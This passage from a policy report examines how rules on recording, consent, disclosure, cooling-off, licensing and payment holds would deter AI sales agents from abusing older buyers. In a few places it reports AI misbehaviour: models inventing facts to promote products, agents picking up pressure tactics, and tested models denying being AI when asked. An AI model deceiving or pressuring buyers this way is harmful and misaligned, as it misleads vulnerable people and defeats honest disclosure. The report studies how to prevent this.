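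That defence is harder to make when an AI does the selling. The agent's instructions, or prompt, apply to every conversation, so an instruction to invent a deadline could be evidence of intent to deceive across thousands of sales. Investigators would not need a former employee to testify about what the owner wanted. This is the strongest reason to think that AI could make abusive selling easier to prove.

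A prompt with no improper instructions proves much less. The models in the book experiment occasionally invented facts when told to promote a product, and an agent can pick up pressure tactics from the sales conversations used to tune it. Neither behavior would necessarily be visible in the prompt, so investigators also need transcripts. They can learn a lot from a sample. If an agent makes a false promise in 1% of its conversations, a random sample of 300 transcripts has about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

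All of this depends on the seller keeping records. In 2024 the FTC extended how long telemarketers must keep them from two years to five. Besides their scripts, which they already had to keep, telemarketers must now keep call details, the names of the service providers that deliver their calls and a copy of each unique prerecorded message, including messages in a cloned voice. Failing to keep the records is itself a violation, so the agency can act against a seller that has destroyed the evidence.

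The rule does not require telemarketers to record whole sales calls. It is also unclear how well the rule fits an AI that composes each reply, because such a system may have no ordinary script or prerecorded message. However, sellers that use automated dialling must keep more call details than those that dial by hand.

The FTC also turned down a World Privacy Forum proposal that telemarketers keep records of any software they use to analyse emotion in a customer's voice, along with any conclusions drawn from it. The FTC said it lacked the evidence to require this but would keep watching the practice. If an AI sales agent learned to recognise loneliness or confusion, its notes on each customer would be some of the most useful evidence an investigator could have.

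### The recording duty for Medicare sales

The duty to record is much stronger for Medicare sales. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the programme, requires insurers to make sure that outside marketers "record all marketing, sales, and enrollment calls" in full, including the sound from web calls. The wording refers to calls and doesn't specify who is speaking, so it should also cover AI agents like the one eHealth uses for screening.

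CMS reviewed earlier recordings of sales calls and found that 80% contained incomplete or incorrect information, according to ThinkAdvisor's *End Call if a Medicare User Refuses Recording* (2022). That figure includes incomplete answers as well as false ones, so it is not a rate of deception. Some callers heard that a plan would add any missing medicine if their doctor asked. Most of them had no way of knowing that this was wrong, so complaints alone would have caught few of these calls.

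CMS extended the duty to record calls to all outside marketers, including firms that only find potential customers, from October 1, 2022. If a customer refuses to be recorded, the agent has to end the call, so a seller cannot avoid being recorded by persuading the customer to refuse.

The terms have since become weaker. A rule issued in April 2026 cut the retention period for sales and marketing calls from ten years to six (Franco, 2026, *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule*). Sellers must keep the audio for three years and can then replace it with a complete transcript. The new terms took effect on October 1, 2026, but sellers must still keep enrolment records for ten years (Allton, 2026, *Keep the transcript; Don't delete the audio*). CMS argued that long retention was a burden and that very old calls were unlikely to help investigate current problems (ThinkAdvisor,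 2026).

Deleting the audio appears to save little. Allton cites CMS's estimate that it saves a typical agent about $67 a year. Across the roughly 100,000 agents and brokers who sell Medicare plans, that is $6.7 million a year, or about 64 cents for each of the 10.5 million people who discuss their options with an agent annually. But investigators lose the speaker's tone, which is often what matters when an older customer complains of pressure. CMS acknowledged that a transcript cannot capture it.

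Software can search transcripts more easily than audio, so an insurer could check every call for the required disclosures instead of listening to a handful. That would be a large improvement on manual supervision, which the 2007 seminar review found weak in 59% of its examinations. Transcripts also let an honest company refute an unfair complaint, which is Allton's main reason for keeping the audio.

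The Medicare duty is a good model for other large sales to older people, with two changes. Sellers should have to keep recordings for longer than six years, because an annuity can carry withdrawal charges for seven, and the seller could otherwise delete the recording before the buyer discovers the problem. Sellers that use AI should also have to keep a note of which model was running and the instructions they gave the agent, which a recording doesn't contain. Fraudsters would ignore such a duty, so it would mainly help detect misconduct by licensed and otherwise lawful sellers.

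### How each detector changes

| Detector | What older practices exposed | What an AI operation exposes | Change with AI | Depends on a duty to keep records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A visible salesperson, premises, printed invitations | Saved messages, but selling that may pass as advice | Weaker for each sale | No |
| People who refuse | Calls, invitations and visits to a limited number of people | Messages to many more people | Stronger for fraud by text unless reporting and tracing fall by more than three quarters; no gain by telephone | No |
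| People nearby | Other guests, relatives at home | Messages that a relative may find later | Weaker for events and visits; little change for calls | No |
| Companies that carry the sale | Venue bookings, telephone bills, card payments | AI and telephone accounts, payment records, searchable transcripts | Stronger where companies review whole conversations; weak where they rely on general filters | Largely |
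| Authorities: finding and linking sales | Shared scripts, premises to raid, staff who talk | Call records, payment details, fewer staff | Weaker, especially against small sellers | Partly |
| Authorities: proving intent | Seized papers, undercover tapes, staff testimony | Prompts, recordings and transcripts covering every sale | Stronger if the records survive | Yes |

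## Testing rules on contact, disclosure and selling conduct

Even good evidence of an abusive sale deters sellers only if a rule makes the abuse expensive. An analyst can test such rules with the same arithmetic used to calculate the cost of AI selling.

### A test for any rule

Testing a rule involves checking whether it raises the cost of each contact, cuts the money the seller keeps from each sale, or relies on someone noticing the abuse. It also helps to check whether the rule still works when the seller is abroad or anonymous.

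Raising the cost of contacts works much better against cheap AI than cutting the margin. With a $1,000 margin, adding $3.34 to the cost of each six-cent AI chat would restore the human break-even rate of 0.34%. The margin would have to fall to about $18 to have the same effect.

A smaller added cost would still help. In the example of one million older people, the AI seller earns an average of 44 cents from each contact in Group C, where one person in 2,000 buys. A rule that added more than that to the cost of each contact would lead the seller to drop all 400,000 people in the group. It would not protect Groups A and B, which human sellers could already reach at a profit.

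Fines and damages add to the cost of each contact only if the seller is likely enough to pay them, and a fraudster who calls from abroad under a false name almost never will. Rules on consent, cancellation and disclosure therefore mostly affect sellers who use their real names and have assets to lose. Those sellers still account for a lot of harmful selling, including the unsuitable annuity sold to the 84-year-old.

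### Consent and damages under US telephone law

The main US law on automated calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991. The statute, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, bans calls to cellphones that use an automatic dialling system or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. A similar ban covers artificial voices on home lines, and another provision protects phones in patients' and guests' rooms in hospitals and homes for older people. The law also applies to calls from abroad to people in the United States.

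A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 or their actual loss, whichever is greater. A court can triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly. The actual-loss option could matter a great deal to someone who lost their savings after such a call, if they can find the caller.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) explains that these voices are artificial because no person is speaking. The agency refused to make an exception for systems sold as the equivalent of a live agent. Callers that use an artificial voice must identify the responsible business at the start of the message and, if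 they are selling something, offer a way to opt out.

The ruling covers only calls that the seller makes, so it doesn't affect eHealth's use of AI to screen people who call about Medicare plans. A seller can therefore avoid the consent rule by advertising a number and waiting for older people to call.

At $500 a call, a seller would have to pay damages on about one call in 150 for the expected penalty to reach $3.34. For an AI telephone call, which costs $4.05 less than a human one in the earlier estimate, the rate needed to offset the saving is one in 123. If courts tripled the damages, paying on about one call in 450 would close the $3.34 gap.

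Few people who receive an unlawful call are likely to sue. At the reporting rates used earlier for fraud by text, an AI seller that contacted 500,000 people would draw about 203 complaints. If everyone who complained collected $500, the seller would pay an average of 20 cents per contact, which is less than the 44 cents it earns in Group C. Triple damages would raise the average to 61 cents and make selling to that group unprofitable.

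Manatt's *One Call, One Damage Award, Holds Texas Federal Court* describes a man on the national do-not-call registry who sued over three calls and ten text messages. The jury awarded him $8,500, and the judge cut this to $6,500, or $500 for each contact. If the seller had contacted other people 13 times each and saved $3.34 per contact, it would have needed to contact about 150 people to cover the award.

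Class actions greatly strengthen the law because one person can sue on behalf of everyone the seller called. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, a jury awarded $400 for each of about 51,000 calls to numbers on the do-not-call registry, and in 2017 the judge tripled the award to about $61 million. Dish was liable even though a contractor had made the calls to sell its television service, so a company that hires an AI calling firm can't assume that the firm will bear the cost. If a class action recovered $500 for every call in a campaign, a one in 150 chance of losing it would return the break-even rate to its level with human callers.

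Sellers can avoid this risk by obtaining consent, so the rule's effect depends on the price of consent. The company behind the 30 million monthly calls about health plans may have obtained it through insurance comparison websites. As shown earlier, Group C isn't worth contacting at $1 a name, even with AI, but if a web form can collect consent for a few cents, the rule has little effect. The FCC tried to raise the price by requiring people to consent to each seller's calls separately, but a federal appeals court struck down that requirement in January 2025, before it took effect.

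### How the courts have weakened the consent rules

The FCC's 2024 ruling carries less weight than when the agency issued it. On June 20, 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that district courts must interpret statutes themselves and aren't bound by an agency's reading, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. They must still give that reading appropriate respect. An AI calling firm could therefore argue in each new case that its system's voice is not artificial. That argument seems likely to fail, since the word naturally describes an AI voice and one federal appeals court applied it to AI-generated speech in 2023.

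The requirement for written consent is less secure. FCC rules require it for sales calls that use an artificial voice, but on February 25, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the TCPA itself requires only consent, which can be oral. The case concerned a pest-control company's calls to a customer. The ruling applies in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent*, 2026). Maatman, Riley and Garippo (2026), in *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*, expect it to encourage challenges to other FCC rules.

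Oral consent is a particular problem for older people with poor memories. A seller could claim that an 82-year-old agreed in an earlier conversation to further calls, and she may not remember whether she did. Unless the seller has to produce a recording, the dispute is her word against the company's.

Text messages are the largest gap. The 2024 ruling covers AI voices, so it doesn't protect people who receive texts written by AI. The ban on automatic dialling systems rarely helps either, because the TCPA defines them as equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and the Supreme Court read that definition narrowly in 2021. A seller working from a list of older people's numbers can usually avoid the ban.

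That leaves the do-not-call rules, which let people sue if they receive more than one unlawful sales call from the same company within 12 months. Courts disagree about whether texts count as calls under these rules. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that texts are calls under the TCPA, according to Troutman's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026). The next month a federal court in Georgia dismissed a do-not-call claim over texts, one of several such rulings that Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not-Call claims* describes. The law is therefore least certain for written messages, where AI cuts the cost of a conversation most and the earlier estimates show the largest growth in contacts.

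Since November 25, 2026, the FCC has let callers name one exclusive method for opting out, such as a keypress, a standard word in a text or a website, according to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Callers previously had to honour any reasonable request to stop. The FCC's order is mainly meant to let people refuse some kinds of informational call without refusing them all, but the new option appears to cover sales calls too. If so, an older person who tells an AI agent to stop calling may find that the request doesn't count because the company accepts requests only through its website. A valid request still ends all marketing from that caller.

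### The dispute over political calls

On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, on cellphones without consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) explains that the request would cover all noncommercial political callers. Each could call a number up to three times in 30 days and would have to offer an automated way to opt out. Similar conditions already apply to noncommercial calls to home lines.

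The group argues that the present rules restrict political speech, and that AI calls would help campaigns reach more voters and speak to them in more languages. It also notes that the FCC already exempts some calls about package deliveries. Opponents include Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, who predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) objects that a limit of three calls per caller would do little to reduce calls when there are so many campaigns and committees. Twenty committees could make 60 calls a month to the same person.

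The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed comments against the petition and, as of October 30, four days before the midterm elections, was still urging the FCC to reject it.

Approval would not legalise AI sales calls, but older people could receive more unsolicited calls from AI voices and find it harder to treat such a call as a warning sign. The FCC said it required consent in 2024 partly because an AI call that someone hadn't agreed to would put them on their guard. A fraudster could also pretend to be calling for a political committee and ask for a donation.

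### Other limits on calls and visits

Federal telemarketing rules also restrict calling hours and require sellers to say who they are and that they are selling something. These rules apply to both human and AI callers, and complying costs almost nothing per call. Their effect depends on penalties, which can be imposed only if violations are detected.

Some exemptions date from a time when a person had to make the calls. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* exempts state-licensed sellers from the state's telemarketing chapter if they complete the sale only after a face-to-face presentation, don't use an automated dialling system, and haven't been told by the customer to stop calling. This covers an insurance agent who rings people to arrange home visits. If an AI made thousands of those calls and booked appointments for the agent, the exemption would depend on whether its dialling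 software counts as an automated system. Texas could settle the question by requiring that a person do the speaking.

Rules on doorstep selling and sales events generally depend on where the sale happens. Germany's 2022 ban on selling food supplements and financial products on coach trips is unusually strong because it removes the organiser's whole margin on those products. But the ban covers travelling sales events, so it would not apply to a seller who makes the same pitch in a chat window.

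A Japanese rule is harder to evade. Customers who bought far more of a product from a doorstep or telephone seller than they could normally need can cancel within a year. The right depends on what the customer bought, so it applies whether a person or an AI persuaded them. It suits older people who have bought repeatedly, as Gould's customers did, but someone has to notice the unused goods within the year.

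### Cases involving AI and automated calls

The best-known penalties for automated calls came from politics, and they show how the law can punish callers whom the authorities can identify. The FCC fined two activists about $5.1 million after they used robocalls to frighten voters in majority-Black areas in 2020. Swenson reports that tens of thousands of people got the calls. If there were 50,000 calls, the fine came to about $100 a call, roughly 30 times the $3.34 needed to restore the human break-even rate. The consultant behind a 2024 call that imitated President Biden's voice was acquitted of criminal charges but still faced fines and civil damages.

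In August 2025 the FTC also sued Air AI, which sold AI calling software and advertised it as a replacement for human sales staff. The agency said the victims were mainly small businesses that had paid for the software, coaching or the right to resell it, and that some had lost as much as $250,000. The case concerned false claims about earnings and refunds, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when a client uses such software to mislead older people.

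### Cooling-off rights

A cooling-off right lets someone cancel a purchase within a set time without giving a reason. In the European Union the standard period is 14 days for purchases made at a distance or away from the seller's premises, such as by telephone, online or at home. Since June 2026, sellers that make contracts through a website or app have also had to provide a withdrawal button there.

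The US federal rule is much narrower. It gives buyers three business days to cancel a purchase of $25 or more made at home, or $130 or more at a temporary location such as a hotel. It excludes insurance, securities, and sales made entirely by telephone or online, which are the sales AI changes most. State laws cover some of these exclusions. California, for example, gives people aged 60 and over 30 days to return many life insurance policies and annuities.

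In the four-group example, suppose buyers cancel 30% of sales and the seller refunds the whole margin each time.

| Seller | Profit with no cancellations | Profit with 30% cancelled | Fall in profit | People contacted after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human chat, $3.40 | $310,000 | $115,000 | 63% | 100,000, as before |
| AI chat, $0.06 | $820,000 | $565,000 | 31% | 500,000, as before |
| Human telephone call, $4.57 | $193,000 | $94,000 | 51% | 10,000, down from 100,000 |
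| AI telephone call, $0.52 | $598,000 | $403,000 | 33% | 100,000, as before |

With cooling-off rights, neither chat seller contacts fewer people. The human chat seller would stop contacting Group B if cancellations rose above 32%, but the AI seller would keep contacting Group C until cancellations reached 88%. Human telephone sellers are the most exposed to cancellations, since they would stop contacting Group B once the rate passed about 9%. Cooling-off rights therefore help the people who cancel, but also give sellers another reason to replace staff with AI.

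The 30% rate is favorable to the rule. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses subject to cooling-off rules and reported in 2014 that customers almost never used their right to cancel. An older buyer may not notice a problem within three days or even 30, especially with a product like an annuity.

Cheap AI conversations could lower the cancellation rate further. An AI seller can afford to ring every buyer daily during the cooling-off period to reassure them, whereas Toyota Shoji had to send senior colleagues to customers who wanted their gold back. A ban on sales contact during this period, unless the customer starts it, would deal with this directly. Regulators could also require the seller to send the cancellation notice to any relative or friend the buyer has named.

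A fraudster won't honour a cancellation, so the right to cancel is useful against fraud only if a bank or card company can return the money without the seller's cooperation.

### Whether disclosing AI protects buyers

The 2019 loan-renewal experiment by Luo and colleagues is the best-known test of how customers respond when told they are talking to a machine. A Chinese financial company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a human caller or a chatbot. Undisclosed bots sold as well as proficient staff, but purchases fell by 79.7% when the bot identified itself before the conversation.

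Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and ended the call sooner. They also thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same system had sold very well when customers weren't told it was a bot. Disclosure reduced sales less when it came late and when customers had previous experience with AI.

If disclosure still had that effect, sellers would have almost no reason to automate telephone sales. In the four-group example, the AI telephone seller's profit would drop from $598,000 to about $80,000, less than the $193,000 it could earn with human callers. The most profitable combination, human callers for Group A and AI for Group B, would earn only about $6,000 more than using people for both. At six cents a chat, however, selling by text would remain slightly profitable even for Group C after an 80% fall in sales.

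Newer evidence suggests that disclosure has a much smaller effect, at least in text. Javo's chat window told website visitors that it was AI, and it still sold as well as the human staff. That trial did not compare disclosed and undisclosed versions, so it can't rule out some loss of sales from disclosure. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labelling the sponsored books did not significantly change what people chose, though the label disclosed a commercial interest and everyone already knew they were using a chatbot. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policy and found that naming AI as the author did not significantly change how much people's views shifted.

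The change may have happened because people are more used to AI and today's systems are more capable. Luo and colleagues found that experience with AI reduced the effect. But an unexpected telephone call about money is different from a chat that a shopper chose to open, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 experiment with current voice models. Older people have on average had less experience of AI, so disclosure might put them off more. Disclosure could plausibly reduce telephone sales by anywhere from about 10% to 80%.

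Some disclosure duties are already in force:

| Place | When people must be told about AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, from August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless the use of AI is obvious | Companies may claim that it was obvious |
| California, from 2019 | When a bot deceives people online about being a bot in order to sell something | Requires intent to mislead and doesn't cover ordinary telephone calls |
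| Utah, from 2024 | When a customer clearly asks; at the start of high-risk conversations in some licensed occupations | Most customers have to think of asking |
| Maine, from 2025 | When a reasonable consumer could otherwise believe they were dealing with a person | Enforcement depends on complaints or checks by the state |

The EU requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. This should be easier to enforce than a duty on every seller, since one provider may serve thousands of sellers. Utah's rule is weaker for someone who is confused or assumes that a friendly caller is a person. It also relies on a truthful answer, and Gressel and colleagues found that models from every major provider they tested would deny being AI. In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring disclosure whenever a caller uses an AI-generated voice on a phone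 call.

Disclosure costs nothing to provide, so it affects sellers only through lost sales. If few sales are lost, the duty changes little. If many are lost, an honest telephone seller in the example loses up to $518,000, which a dishonest one keeps by staying silent. Regulators therefore need to check compliance themselves. They could do so cheaply by calling sellers or by searching recordings for the disclosure, since it should appear in the first few seconds of every call.

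Even when disclosure works, it only gives a buyer a reason to be cautious. An 84-year-old who is told that the voice is artificial doesn't learn from that whether he can get his money out of an annuity next year.

### Suitability duties, licences and supervision

Suitability rules in most US states require an insurance agent who recommends an annuity to ask about the buyer's age, income, savings and need for cash, and to have reasonable grounds for thinking it meets the buyer's needs. Insurers must supervise these sales. A separate federal rule requires brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary customers when they recommend securities.

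A properly enforced suitability rule would have stopped the 84-year-old's purchase. But much like a cooling-off right, the rule removes some sales after the seller has already paid for the conversations, so it does little to discourage an AI seller from contacting more people. AI can ask the suitability questions at almost no cost, and an insurer could refuse to issue a policy until it had checked the answers in the transcript.

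Licensing adds a person to the process. Most state insurance licensing is based on a model law that requires a person to hold a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. Soliciting includes urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. An AI that spends three weeks befriending a widow and asking about her savings, then passes her to a licensed agent, may never solicit in this sense. The agent's part might last an hour, which barely raises the break-even rate but limits how many sales the firm can make.

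Extending the licence requirement to any conversation that prepares someone for a regulated purchase would have a larger effect. Each contact would cost several dollars again because a licensed person would have to take part, and Group C would be safe from this seller. But the rule would also stop useful services like eHealth's screening, which seems too great a loss. A reasonable compromise would be to require licensed involvement only when the seller starts the contact and the buyer is over a certain age, or when the purchase exceeds a set amount.

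Whether the threat of losing a licence deters misconduct depends on what happens afterwards. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Egan, Matvos and Seru examined the records of all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

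About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. On these figures, about 72 of every 100 advisers caught would still be working in the industry a year later. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct on record. Misconduct was also more common in counties with many older residents, which suggests that some firms rely on customers who don't check an adviser's history.

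Regulators and customers knew about the advisers in the study because each had a licence, an identity and a public disciplinary record. An AI sales agent has none of these, so a firm caught using one that pressures confused customers could switch it off and buy the same system under another name. A software supplier could also sell an agent trained on bad practices to a hundred brokers at once.

Regulators could close this gap by requiring each licensed firm to name a person responsible for its AI sales agent and to report which supplier provided it. They could then see whether firms with the same supplier drew similar complaints. Correcting a fault could also be much faster than retraining advisers, since one change to the system would apply to every conversation. The requirement could only apply to licensed firms, so it would not cover unlicensed sellers abroad.

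### The EU ban on exploiting age

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed to have it, so an authority doesn't need to prove that the seller meant to exploit anyone. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of AI that targets older people with deceptive personalised offers or scams.

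Lawful but aggressive selling is a harder case. A company could say that its agent was equally persuasive with everyone, or that a poor purchase was not a significant harm. If the agent pressed harder in the actor test suggested earlier when the actor showed signs of memory loss, an authority would have good grounds for saying that it exploited a vulnerability. Proving that the system distorted a real customer's decision would still be difficult, and nobody would run the test without first suspecting the company.

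The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The AI seller in the four-group example earns $820,000 in profit. If its turnover were about $1 million, its maximum fine would be about $70,000, less than a tenth of that profit, even if the authorities were certain to catch it. The ban is a serious threat to a large insurer, but the small sellers that AI makes newly profitable could treat the fine as a modest business expense unless the authorities also shut the system down or recover customers' money under other laws.

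## Testing controls on payments, telephone networks and data suppliers

A small seller that can treat a fine as a business expense still has to reach its customers and collect their money, and it often buys their names. Banks, telephone carriers and data suppliers are chokepoints because many sellers must use them. Regulators can require these companies to check, delay or refuse a seller's business.

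### Why these controls depend less on the price of persuasion

A bank that stops half of all payments to fraudsters protects the same share of customers whether a person or an AI talked them into paying. The table applies this 50% block rate to text chats in the four-group example, using the tuned AI model. Here the seller is a fraudster, so each buyer whose payment goes through loses the whole $1,000 margin.

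| Share of money blocked | Human staff: profit | Human staff: buyers' losses | AI: profit | AI: buyers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $310,000 | $650,000 | $820,000 | $850,000 |
| 21% | $173,500 | $513,500 | $641,500 | $671,500 |
| 50% | $66,000 | $100,000 | $395,000 | $425,000 |
| 88% | Stops selling | $0 | $72,000 | $102,000 |

Blocking half the money cuts the AI seller's profit by 52% and the human seller's by 79%. The human seller also stops contacting Group B, while the AI seller still contacts all 500,000 people in Groups A, B and C. The AI seller drops Group C only when more than 88% of the money is blocked, the same threshold as for cancellations. If a chat cost 1.3 cents, as it might in a year, the threshold would be 97%. Payment controls are therefore unlikely to stop cheap AI sellers from trying, but they cut buyers' losses at least in proportion to the money blocked.

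Sellers can also avoid these controls. Some send couriers to collect cash or gold, some take cryptocurrency, and some call through foreign carriers that American regulators can't easily reach. These routes usually still involve a domestic company. The victim withdraws cash from a bank or makes a bank transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange, and a foreign call has to enter the US network through an American carrier. But the bank sees only a customer moving their own money, which is harder to recognise as fraud than a payment to a known fraudster.

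Suing foreign sellers directly is slow. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), gathering evidence abroad can mean hiring foreign lawyers and asking a foreign court for help, and many countries won't enforce a US civil penalty. The agency therefore prioritizes cases against companies that give foreign sellers access to American payment and telephone systems. In 2025 Paddle, a British payment processor with an American subsidiary, agreed to pay $5 million over allegations that it had collected card payments for Restoro and Reimage, technical-support sellers in Cyprus. The two sellers allegedly used deceptive pop-up warnings to sell computer repairs people didn't need.

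### Payment holds and trusted contacts

A payment hold lets a bank or investment firm delay a transaction that looks suspicious. A trusted contact is someone the customer names in advance, whom the firm may call if it is worried. The contact gets no control over the money.

The best evidence on trusted contacts and delayed withdrawals comes from a model law that NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, adopted in 2016. It allows but does not require brokers and investment advisers to call a trusted contact and delay a suspicious withdrawal from an older client's account, generally for 15 to 25 days. Thirty states had adopted similar rules by the end of 2020. Because they did so at different times, *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) could compare states that had the rules with states that did not yet have them.

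Reports of elder financial abuse fell by 15% relative to the average, according to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary of the published study. The 2022 working paper reported a fall of 3% of a standard deviation in the first year and 7% in the second. The two sets of figures can be consistent, although the second looks much smaller, if the number of reports varies a lot between counties and months.

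A fall in reports could also mean that advisers were settling cases by telephone instead of reporting them. Carlin and colleagues checked this against police records, which also showed a fall in financial crimes against older people, especially high-value crimes. They found no rise in regulatory action against advisers or in customer complaints. The head of Alabama's securities division told them that advisers resolved nine in ten cases by calling a trusted contact, and that the power to stop a payment was a last resort.

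Socially isolated older people benefited most, which is encouraging because lonely people may also be the most willing to keep talking to an AI seller. But the study covers 2014 to 2020 and includes a lot of theft by relatives and caregivers, which rarely involves a sales pitch. In a sample of cases cited in the study, 51% involved strangers and 36% involved family members. The effect on selling may therefore be larger or smaller than 15%.

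Cheap persuasion matters during a payment hold because a fraudster can keep reassuring the victim until the money moves. At the chat prices used earlier, 15 days of conversation would cost about $227 with human staff and $4 with the tuned model. A hold that only delays the payment is therefore weaker against AI than one that involves a relative or a bank employee.

Banks have less uniform powers than investment firms. About half of US states let them hold payments when they suspect elder exploitation, according to a 2025 survey cited in Moore & Van Allen's *Newly Enacted North Carolina Law Seeks to Encourage Proactive Efforts*. Two bills in Congress would extend these powers nationally:

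- The *Strengthening Transaction Oversight and Preventing Payments Fraud Act of 2026* covers incoming money. It would let a bank hold deposited cheques and incoming wire transfers on reasonable suspicion of fraud, which could trap money in the accounts that criminals use to receive it. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 51–0.
- The *STOP Senior Fraud Act* (2026) would let institutions delay or refuse transactions that may involve the exploitation of older or vulnerable people.

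The first bill sets no time limit on holds and leaves that to federal regulators, according to *Proposed House Bill Aims to Expand Holds for Suspected Fraudulent Checks* (Gorshein, Nionakis and colleagues, 2026). An honest recipient could therefore wait a long time for a pension payment or money from a house sale. In Britain, since October 30, 2024, a bank may delay a payment by at most 72 extra hours, and only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*.

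Even a good screen stops many lawful payments. Suppose a bank checks a million payments by older customers, of which 200 are going to fraudsters. A screen that catches half the frauds and wrongly stops one lawful payment in 1,000 would hold 100 fraudulent payments and about 1,000 lawful ones. If the average fraud were $10,000, the bank would save its customers about $1,000 for each lawful payment it delayed. That seems worth a one-day delay, but much less clearly worth a delay of two weeks, when the customer may lose a place in a care home.

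### Making banks refund victims in the UK

Banks normally refund customers whose card details are stolen, but when a fraudster persuades a customer to send the money, the bank can say the customer authorised the payment. British regulators call this kind of fraud an authorised push payment scam, and since October 2024 most UK payment firms have had to refund victims.

The firm that sent the money must usually reimburse the customer within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the firm that received it bears half the cost. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 and refuse a customer who was careless. It cannot do either if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves, which should help many older people with dementia.

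Fraudsters keep the stolen money even when victims are refunded, so the rule reduces fraud only if firms stop more payments to avoid having to refund them. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that firms did stop more payments, adding payment holds, customer warnings and closer monitoring of accounts that receive money. In the first year, the value of scam payments was about 21% below its 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year, and there were about 34,800 fewer cases.

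The rule applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and relied partly on differences between firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This fits with the rule working, because the worst firms had the most to lose. Some of the difference could be chance, since firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year, but a fall of more than half at all five is hard to explain that way.

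Firms refunded 65% of all the money lost to these scams, including scams the rule doesn't cover, up from 54% before the rule. The regulator, the PSR (2026), gives a rate of 88% for claims that qualify, or £316 million over the 18 months to March 2026. *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, from the British consumer group Which?, gives 97% for covered claims. The 65% figure is the most useful to a victim who doesn't know whether the rule applies, although rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%.

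Banks had worried that customers would become careless if they expected a refund. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, and there is little sign that behaviour changed. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the refund policy existed, so this is weak evidence against the banks' concern.

Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and administration, so the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Some of the fraud probably moved to payments outside the rule. Losses on international transfers rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025, and scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though these payments were already growing before the rule. If the whole international increase is counted as a cost, and an estimated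 £18 million is added to the benefit for scams that victims had not yet reported, the net effect is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

The evaluation is least informative about the long investment scams that take the most money from older Americans. British victims take up to 18 months on average to report these scams, so the first year's data miss many of them. The regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

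If banks blocked 21% of the money in the four-group example, the AI seller's profit would fall by 22%, but it would still contact as many people. A US rule like Britain's would therefore help many victims without making AI fraud unprofitable. Such a rule would not help the 84-year-old with the unsuitable annuity, because the British rule excludes disputes about the quality or terms of a real product.

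American banks argue that they already carry most of the burden even though scams begin on social media or telephone networks. Members of both parties in Congress agree that scams usually begin there, according to American Banker's *Inside the $16.6B fight to stop America's scam epidemic*. The banks' argument has some force because they see the payment, while only a platform or carrier can see the scammer's approach that led to it.

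### Sharing the duty in Australia and blocking accounts in Singapore

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework will test that argument. It covers banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms, with one complaints body for all three. Most of the duties begin on March 31, 2027, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page from ASIC, the country's financial markets regulator, so there are no results yet.

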